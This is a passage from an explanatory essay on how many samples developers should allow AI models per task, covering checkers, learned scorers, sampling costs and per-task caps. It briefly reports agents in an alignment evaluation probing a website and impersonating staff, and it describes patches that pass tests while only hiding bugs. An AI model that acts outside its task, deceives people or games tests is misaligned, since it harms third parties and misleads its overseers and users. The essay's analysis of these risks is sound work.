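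| 10 | 3.9% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 31.5% | 7.9% |
| 1,000 | 79.5% | 19.9% |

Safe solutions outnumber harmful ones by four to one at every N, so lowering the cap gives up four safe solutions for every harmful one it prevents. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much damage an open system would do. A second check for changes to access controls would remove the harmful patches without losing the safe ones, but unlike a cap, it would not limit harms that nobody has thought to check for.

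Agents sometimes cause trouble outside their task. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, includes a November 2026 incident report in its publication list, *Our latest work*. The report describes how agents in another organization's alignment evaluation probed Epoch's website and impersonated staff, though they reached no private data. A checker that looked only at an agent's final answer would miss such behaviour, and running more agents creates more chances for it.

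Even a proof checker confirms only that a proof establishes its formal statement. If that statement mistranslates the intended theorem, a valid proof is useless to the person who asked for it. The original version of MiniF2F contained several erroneous statements, which a later release corrected.

### Who loses most

A low cap reduces the success rate only slightly on easy tasks, which the first few samples usually solve, and on nearly impossible ones, which even 64 samples rarely solve. The next table assumes an exact checker.

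| Chance that one sample is correct | Success with N = 4 | Success with N = 64 | Lost by capping at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 93.8% | 100% | 6 points |
| 1 in 20 | 18.5% | 96.2% | 78 points |
| 1 in 200 | 2.0% | 27.4% | 25 points |
| 1 in 2,000 | 0.2% | 3.2% | 3 points |

Low sample limits most hurt people whose tasks are hard for the model but not impossible. After k attempts, one more adds p(1−p)^k to the chance of success, where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Bae (2026), in *Give Up to Get More*, points out that this gain is largest at p = 1/(k+1). A fifth attempt therefore helps most on tasks that the model solves one time in five.

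Adding a second model to the reference policy can help with hard tasks, but only if it does better on the tasks the first model still fails. On MATH, Iyengar found a correlation of 0.80 between the success rates of Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B on individual problems, so the two models mostly failed the same problems.

Low limits also make users less likely to receive unusual but correct solutions, and benchmarks may not show this loss. Suppose 30% of a model's patches hide a bug's symptoms and one in 1,000 repairs its cause. If both kinds pass the tests, the task counts as solved either way, but with a cap of 4 samples, users receive the real repair at most 0.4% of the time. Majority voting can make rare solutions even less likely to reach users, because it returns a correct answer only if it is the most common in the batch. Yu and colleagues' penalty on unusual answers could have a similar effect.

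Developers who set a low cap may also look worse than their competitors. The PutnamBench leaderboard ranks provers by the number of problems solved, although it also lists their sample counts. Pythagoras-Prover leads with 93 problems at 2,048 samples. It solved 48 at 32 samples, and stopping there would have put it behind Goedel-Prover-V2, which solved 86 with 184 samples and self-correction. Leang and colleagues also mention a closed system, Seed-Prover, that solved 331 problems with an unclear amount of compute, so nobody can compare it at an equal sample count.

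A competitor that samples more will solve more problems with an exact checker, but with a learned scorer it may only appear to do better. In the one-in-100 example, a company that moved from 16 samples to 64 could advertise a higher average score while its users got worse results. Comparing systems at the same sample count, using labels that don't come from the scorer, would reduce the pressure to match such a competitor.

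### Sampling is getting cheaper

Expense has kept many sample counts low, but it is becoming less of a constraint. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, cost about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. If costs kept falling 13-fold a year, a budget that buys 4 samples today would buy 52 of the same quality in a year.

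The cost of reaching a given level of performance falls fastest when that level is new, by about 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year after two years. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, so the rate for long coding tasks could be different.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds that list prices per token, adjusted for model quality, fell much more slowly, by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. At that rate, a budget for 4 samples would buy about 7 a year later. The two figures are compatible because Roodman and Bye follow the cheapest way to reach a fixed score, whereas Zhu tracks prices across the whole market. Zhu could not establish any decline in the quality-adjusted price of a completed task, but says the data are too limited to test Epoch's result.

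Other costs may fall more slowly than the price of generating text. A reader commenting on Roodman and Bye's article pointed to retries, checking and the person who signs off on the work. These still limit how often a company can run a long coding task. But developers are making repeated runs cheaper too. *SWE-Replay* (2026) describes a method that cut the cost of repeated attempts on SWE-bench Verified by up to 17.4% while resolving more issues. A developer who has relied on cost to keep N low should therefore set an explicit cap before more samples become affordable.

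### One cap or several

A single cap for every task is simple to enforce, but it has to be too low for tasks with exact checkers or too high for tasks with poor ones. Suppose half of a developer's tasks have an exact checker and a 1-in-20 chance of success per sample, and the other half use the scorer that is fooled by one output in 100.

| Caps | Success with the exact checker | True quality with the learned scorer |
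|---|---|---|
| 10 for all tasks | 40% | 0.822 |
| 64 for all tasks | 96% | 0.518 |
| 64 with the exact checker, 10 with the scorer | 96% | 0.822 |

Separate caps give the better result on both halves, provided harmful outputs are rare enough to allow 64 samples. If the harm rate is the same for every task, the limit on harm across all requests depends only on the average cap. Giving 64 samples to a tenth of requests and 4 to the rest makes the average 10, so harmful outputs reach users at most 10 times as often as without selection. A uniform cap of 10 has the same overall limit, but separate caps put more of the risk on users whose requests get 64 samples.

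The stakes can matter as much as the checker. If the tests for the 1-in-200 task pass one wrong patch in 1,000, about five passing patches are correct for every wrong one. Attempts are then worthwhile only if a wrong patch does less than five times as much damage as a correct one does good. Stroebl and colleagues likewise suggest that a higher N may be reasonable for low-stakes code, but they have no evidence on how much damage bugs do in practice.

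Varying N by difficulty is harder, because a developer has to know which tasks the model can solve. Bae surveyed 221 papers on dividing computation among tasks and found at least 13 that give the hardest tasks the most attempts. This works well when a model solves most tasks. On hard task sets, the best such rule spent some attempts on hopeless tasks and captured at most 13% of the possible gain, even when given the true success rates.

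Bae did better by starting with estimates from a related model's past results on the same problems. The program updated these estimates after each failure and favoured the problems that looked most solvable. On the hardest set, with an average budget of 16 attempts per problem, this raised the share solved from 14% to 27%. Without such a history, no method beat giving each unsolved problem one attempt in turn. The gain also almost disappeared when the checker accepted 5% of wrong answers.

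This approach suits test suites and training runs, which repeat the same problems, but not new user requests, which have no history. Developers can still base caps for those requests on the checker and the stakes, which are easier to judge in advance. Competitive pressure tempts developers to class a doubtful checker as exact, so a high cap should require a measured false-pass rate. To show with 95% confidence that tests pass fewer than one in 1,000 wrong patches, a developer needs the tests to reject every patch in a sample of about 3,000 independent wrong ones.
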